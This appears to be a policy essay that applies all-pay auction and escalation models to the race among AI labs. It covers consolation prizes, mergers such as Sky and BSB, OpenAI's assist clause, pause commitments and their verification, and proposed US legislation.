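A prize for the runner-up also reduces spending, but how much depends on who pays for it. If two equal bidders compete for $100 in an all-pay auction and the winner must give $20 to the loser, their average combined spending falls from $100 to $60. If a sponsor pays the $20 instead, it falls only to $80. Taking the money from the winner reduces spending twice as much because it makes first place worth $20 less as well as making second place worth $20 more.

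A consolation prize can also attract another competitor. Suppose a third equal bidder joins, and the prizes are $80 for first place, $20 for second and nothing for third. A bidder who spends nothing comes last and gets nothing, and in equilibrium no other bid does better on average. The three bidders therefore expect to gain nothing and again spend $100 between them. Paying the winner $60 and both losers $20 would reduce their total spending to $40, but somebody would have to stop more people from entering just to collect $20.

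Some AI companies already have consolation prizes without any special scheme. Alphabet has invested in Anthropic, so it would lose less if Anthropic won than if OpenAI did. The chance of selling the team may also encourage more people to start small labs.

### Choosing who can compete

Removing the strongest competitor can make the others spend more. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) show in *Rigging the lobbying process* that a politician who wants as much money as possible from lobbyists may gain by excluding those who value the prize most.

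Suppose A values the prize at $100, B at $60 and C at $55. C stays out, and A and B spend an expected total of $48. If the politician excludes A, the expected total rises to about $53 because B and C are nearly evenly matched. If C values the prize at only $50, excluding A lowers the total to about $46. So exclusion raises spending only if the remaining bidders are evenly matched and value the prize highly enough. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* suggests that this may explain why some politicians reduce the number of contestants.

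A government that wants less spending can instead remove B, leaving A to face C, who values the prize at $55. Total expected spending then falls from $48 to about $43. Helping the weaker bidder can increase spending. If a subsidy raises B's valuation from $60 to $80, total expected spending rises from $48 to $72. Cheap public computing power for labs just behind the leader could likewise intensify the race, although it might still benefit customers and make the industry less concentrated.

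Limits on entry have less predictable results. If A and B are the two strongest bidders in an all-pay auction, keeping C out changes nothing, because C wouldn't have bid anyway. In Tullock's simplest contest, where spending only improves the odds, going from four equal bidders to two reduces total spending from $75 to $50. Fewer labs also meant a lower risk of disaster in most of the models of shared danger. But a licence that protects existing labs from competition makes it more valuable to be one of them, so companies may spend heavily to get a licence before entry closes.

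### The satellite television merger

Rivals can also end a costly contest by merging. Rupert Murdoch's Sky Television started broadcasting in February 1989. British Satellite Broadcasting (BSB) launched its satellite service in April 1990 with a different transmission system and a square antenna, the "squarial". Many viewers were unsure which equipment to buy and bought neither. The two companies merged that November.

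Both companies lost money. In early 1990 Sky was losing an estimated $5 million a week, but The Christian Science Monitor's *British Rivals Fight `Star Wars'* reported that Murdoch was prepared to sustain losses for five years. If BSB's investors believed this, they had good reason to give up, as in models where a rival has a reputation for never quitting. The two companies also bid up the price of film rights, which benefited Hollywood studios, according to Terra Media's *British Satellite Broadcasting*.

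By the end of October 1990, BSB was struggling to raise its next round of money. Only 175,000 of the 1.2 million homes with satellite equipment had its square aerials. *Satellite TV Company in U.K. Faces Hurdles* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) put the combined investment of BSB and its rival Sky at $2.4 billion.

The merger ended much of the spending. The Media Leader's *BSkyB*, written a year later, reports that combined operating losses fell from £11 million a week to about £1.5 million, a saving of nearly £500 million a year. The new company, BSkyB, ran five channels instead of the two rivals' combined nine, and no longer had to advertise against a competitor. Some of the improvement came from growth in viewers, who might have bought satellite dishes without the merger. The merger didn't recover the money already lost, and a year later BSkyB still had debts of more than £1.3 billion.

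The main objection was that viewers had lost the benefits of competition. Michael Grade, who ran the rival broadcaster Channel 4, wrote that "monopolies are always cheaper than competition". The government cleared the deal in December 1990, but the broadcasting regulator had already decided to end BSB's contract, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990), so BSkyB needed a different licence.

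Regulators were still dealing with the consequences more than ten years later. According to the legal scholar Tony Prosser, BSkyB made promises after a 1996 review, including one to publish its wholesale prices for cable companies. In 2002 the competition authority decided that BSkyB was dominant in the wholesale supply of premium sports and film channels, but did not find enough grounds to conclude that it had abused that position. The Office of Fair Trading (2003) rejected two requests to change the decision.

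Competition law is likely to be a bigger obstacle for the largest AI labs, because a merger helps most when it leaves no serious rival. If three equal bidders in an all-pay auction become two, together they still spend the full value of the prize on average. The spending disappears only when two become one, which is when regulators have most reason to object. *Sky Wars* (Gilbert and Ratliff, 2007) analyses EchoStar's failed attempt to buy DirecTV, the only other satellite broadcaster covering the whole continental United States. A merger of American labs would also leave Chinese labs competing.

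### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI described a way to end a race without a merger. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

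The clause would save money and reduce the pressure to cut corners if one lab were clearly ahead, but it would help less in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. The rival would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably say that the rival wasn't ahead. In several models, close races are the most dangerous, so the clause might fail when it was most needed.

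OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival was close enough to success and cared enough about safety. If it stepped aside, its help could speed up the leader unless the two agreed to spend the extra time and staff on safety. If other labs expected OpenAI to step aside near the end, they would have a stronger reason to race for the lead earlier.

It is unclear whether the promise still applies. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's new principles, published that April as *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), leave the promise out. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Collaborating for a time is a much weaker commitment than giving up the race. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that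 OpenAI will no longer step aside, but the new principles don't explicitly withdraw the old promise. OpenAI now also has investors who expect it to compete.

### Which kind of overbidding each remedy reduces

| Remedy | Spending more than the prize is worth | Bidding above equilibrium | Racing faster than rivals would jointly choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid cap on bids | Prevents it if the cap is low enough | Limits the size of a mistake | Helps if computing power determines speed |
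| Windfall clause | Cuts spending, but also what the winner keeps | No direct effect | Reduces it if firms value the donations |
| Consolation prize | Reduces it unless more rivals enter | No direct effect | Reduces it by narrowing the gap |
| Excluding the strongest bidder | Can make it worse | No direct effect | Can make it worse if the others are close |
| Merger | Ends the contest between the merging firms | Ends the contest between them | Outside rivals keep racing |
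| Assist clause | Saves spending late in the race | No direct effect | Helps if one lab is clearly ahead |

A cap of $29 each in the first example raises average spending but limits the total to $58. Without the cap, the two bidders occasionally spend more than $100 between them. A government worried about a financial crash might therefore want a cap even if it increased average spending.

The windfall clause and consolation prizes are better suited to the third kind of overbidding, because they reduce the reward for being ahead, which causes most of the excess speed in the models of shared danger. But the case for them is almost entirely theoretical. The evidence of lower losses is clearest for the merger, but it comes from a single industry where no disaster threatened anyone outside the two companies.

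Changing the prize does little to help bidders who have misunderstood the contest, because Shubik's paradox arises with a 50-cent prize just as it does with a dollar. A cap on bids would help them more. With a 50-cent cap in the Bari auctions, no pair of bidders could have spent more between them than the one-euro prize.

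## Commitments to slow down or stop

The bidders in Bari could have agreed to stop at 50 cents. But neither would have had much reason to trust the other, because whoever was behind could have gained by raising once more. Labs and governments that promise to slow down have the same problem.

### What makes a promise believable

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can gain by giving up some of its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy will believe it means to fight. Similarly, a lab that wants its rivals to believe it will stay stopped needs to give up some of its options for restarting.

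Rivals have to be able to see whether the lab is keeping its promise, and the lab has to lose more by breaking it than it would gain. Suppose that secretly resuming development would earn a lab $5 billion. A $6 billion fine would deter it if outsiders were certain to notice. If they had only a 50% chance of noticing, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion.

The promise should also depend on what the rivals do, because a lab that will stop whatever happens gives a rival that prefers racing no reason to stop. But it is difficult to make a promise both conditional and hard to break. For example, a lab that has sold its chips can't resume if a rival cheats. One way to do both is to bind the lab to a rule instead of a pause, such as a law that requires it to stay stopped for as long as inspectors confirm that its rivals have stopped too.

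### Unilateral, conditional and joint commitments

| Commitment | Problem it solves | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: a lab stops whatever others do | Somebody has to stop first | Rivals may carry on |
| Conditional: a lab stops if others do | Fear of being the only one to stop | Everyone may wait for everyone else |
| Joint: all stop on the same date | Each would rather stop second | Secret cheating, and rivals who never signed |

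In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race ends if one firm visibly stops at the ceiling. A lab that stops unilaterally also gives rivals some evidence that it isn't the type that never quits. But if the rivals would race regardless, the lab mainly loses its position.

If two labs each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. They can avoid this by each promising to pause on a set date, such as 1 March, if the other has signed the same promise by then. A common date may be enough if each lab prefers to pause when the other does, as in a stag hunt. If each would gain by racing while the other pauses, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs inspectors and a penalty for cheating.

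### From Davos to the Paris Call

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if everyone joined, but they named no date, trigger or way to check compliance. Their remarks don't show which game they think they are in, because players would want everyone to stop in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in an escalation trap.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter didn't oblige its signatories to stop work.

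Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: each lab would admit outside evaluators, labs in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the proposal within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Nvidia sells chips to many of the bidders, so like the auctioneer in Shubik's game it earns more when they keep bidding, though that doesn't make Huang's objections wrong.

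Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for four layers of safety controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary but leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

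The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model of three racing labs, it doesn't slow the race because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. The audits could reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but even if every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. If the labs also coordinated their speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

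The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. None of these agreements commits a lab to go slower than it otherwise would, though auditors and incident reports would help anyone enforcing a later speed limit.

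### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals.

- It delayed pretraining, the main early stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it at once.
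- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 people into safety and security work, including several senior leaders of capability research.

Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that no incident had prompted it. He could extend the delay if progress falls short by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

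These are weak commitments by Schelling's standards. Anthropic can reverse any of them, and Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. None depends on what rivals do. Outsiders can easily see the release pause, but rivals learned of the pretraining delay only after it had begun. The release pause may also make Anthropic harder to monitor, because its internal models can now get further ahead of its public ones.

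The steps may still show that Anthropic is willing to slow down, if it gives up enough by taking them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Investors don't seem to have expected much damage, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. They may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that it would make an accident or harsh regulation less likely, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

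The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start its next training run with better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it. The forecasters estimate that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. So a two-week rule about how Anthropic uses its own models may reduce the danger more than a six-week delay in which Anthropic loses much of its lead.

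### The law Amodei proposes

Amodei also wants Congress to impose similar rules on every company at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would also have to accept outside testing and embedded evaluators, who would work inside the lab with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or release if a model's safeguards were too weak for its capabilities.

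The most novel part of the law limits how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. A significantly more capable model could not be used to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that if the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The ranges around these median estimates are wide.

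A law of this kind would be a joint commitment, binding all American labs at once and costly to break. It would address the weakness of Anthropic's voluntary steps, which leave rivals free to use the same six weeks to catch up.

Lifland supports the waiting period but objects to making the rest of the pace depend on safety assessments, because the science behind them is too weak. He prefers caps on the computing power that labs use for AI research. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a general pause is infeasible and undesirable. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

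### Promises to pause at danger thresholds

Several labs had already promised in writing to hold back models that became too dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, with an exception for extreme emergencies. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Time reported that it would now delay development if it both led the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

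Other labs have written similar conditions into their policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's framework from the same year, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

These conditions protect a careful lab from being the only one to stop. They also let one reckless lab release all the others from their promises, and each lab decides for itself whether that has happened. If a promise applies only to the lab in the lead, and three labs are within weeks of one another, each can reasonably say that it isn't the leader, so none has to stop. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival has the same weakness.

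Amodei also promises in his essay that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that it was impossible to build AI safely. Outsiders can't observe what a company believes, so they could never tell whether Anthropic had broken this promise.

### What inspectors can and cannot see

Inspectors can count chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and demand for electricity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research suggesting that regulators could monitor chips to check compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from serving it to customers. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and some work is both.

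In 2023, OpenAI promised its safety researchers 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, for work on keeping superintelligent AI under control. Outsiders had no way to check whether it kept the promise. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the researchers had never received that share.

What inspectors need to see depends on the rule, as Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out.

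| Rule | What an inspector must be able to see |
|---|---|
| Pause on all research | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Pause on capability research | The same for capability research, and that work labelled as safety really is safety research |
| Delay before new models help with AI research | Which model the researchers are using |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | How the lab classifies its computing power |
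| Ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, which outside assessors must estimate |

A full pause on research is the easiest commitment to check, but it also stops the safety work that makes a pause worthwhile. Although a ceiling on risk targets the danger itself, nobody can measure that risk directly.

A large training run usually occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so monthly inspections would have a good chance of catching one, but a 14-day wait could begin and end between visits. Verifying the wait would require someone in the lab at the time or records that the lab couldn't alter. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. To protect the lab's trade secrets, the evaluators could tell rivals only whether it was obeying the rule. But even they might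 miss a better training method that a researcher worked out during a pause and saved for later.

Governments also have a security reason to resist inspection. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is idle also learns its location and size.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

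Inspections can deter countries from cheating on a pause without catching every violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, but 1 if the rival catches it and restarts development. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 2.5 once *p* exceeds about 32%.

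Inspectors must catch the cheat before it overtakes its rival. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to catch up. Inspectors must then find violations faster, which costs more.

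| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, which ends the agreement even though the gap between the two countries hasn't changed. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, when the scheduled end of the pause is too close for cheating to succeed. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A two-month delay in restarting after a violation shortens the agreement to 10.9 months. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research extends it to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both countries.

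Agreement is harder between rivals with equal computing power. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the standard cost, the two countries would never agree to it.

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these limits. The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast for a real treaty. The more general result is that growth in computing power makes a pause harder to keep, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer. The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting.

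Deterrence also fails if the threat to restart isn't credible. If racing initially carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheating rival advance than resume racing. The rival knows this, so monitoring won't stop it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible. In this case, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

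### Limiting both risk and delay

A government might promise the public that the risk from AI will never exceed a certain level in any month, and promise its companies that they won't fall more than a year behind schedule. Gan's analysis of ceilings and deadlines shows that it may not be able to keep both promises.

In the example, development takes 18 months at full speed, so a one-year delay allows 30. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling of roughly 1% a month allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, no policy can meet both the one-year limit on delay and the danger ceiling.

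A lab can come close to this minimum by spending the extra time on safety first and then following its original development schedule. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a lab that starts 12 months late can follow the old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Putting all the remaining computing power into safety reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only a little more productive than the strategy requires. However, customers would get nothing for the first two years, and no company is likely to volunteer for that. If safety research is as productive as the example assumes, the version that takes the least service away from customers needs only seven and a half months of safety work at the start, and customers lose about 4% of five years' service.

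A promise that may be impossible to keep isn't credible, however large the penalty for breaking it. A law with both limits would therefore have to specify in advance which one takes priority if they conflict.

### Rivals abroad

If American labs slow down, Chinese labs may catch up. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports tighter export controls.

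*Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that the risk of a catastrophe depends on how American labs slow down. If the leader and the follower both race throughout, the risk of a catastrophe somewhere is 80%. If the follower still races but the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. But a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the total to 97%, and making the leader use older models for research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones.

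This is a serious problem for Amodei's waiting period, which also delays the models that labs use for research. The AI Futures Project's example of such a delay is nine months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would presumably do less harm and less good. All these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%.

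Better security can make up for some of the time lost in a pause by slowing the follower's catch-up. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader increases its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as export controls might, increases it to 13.5 months. Anthropic's work on protecting its model weights could therefore help with pacing as well as with preventing theft.

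### Protecting incumbents

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", an industry's use of regulation for its own benefit. Audits and evaluators do burden small companies more. If complying cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a lab with revenue of $500 million would spend 20%.

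But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small companies would be exempt, and slowing the leaders would help followers catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, whereas a company looking for protection would normally prefer one lenient federal rule. The large labs could still gain if a common speed limit let them spend less on racing each other, much as Sky and BSB saved money by merging. That would be a reason to examine the law's details closely, but it wouldn't show that the danger was invented.

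### Antitrust law

Labs that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. In his September essay, Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public from unsafe work.

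Conditional promises can be legally risky even without an agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using an earnings call to tell its only rival how the two could end a price war. A lab that publicly offers to delay its next model if its competitors do the same might face a similar complaint, although regulators could see a pause for safety differently from an attempt to raise prices.

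A purely unilateral delay avoids this problem, and so does a law, because companies that obey the same law aren't making a deal with one another. Such a law is more likely to pass than it was before the midterm elections. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so the White House may still oppose one.
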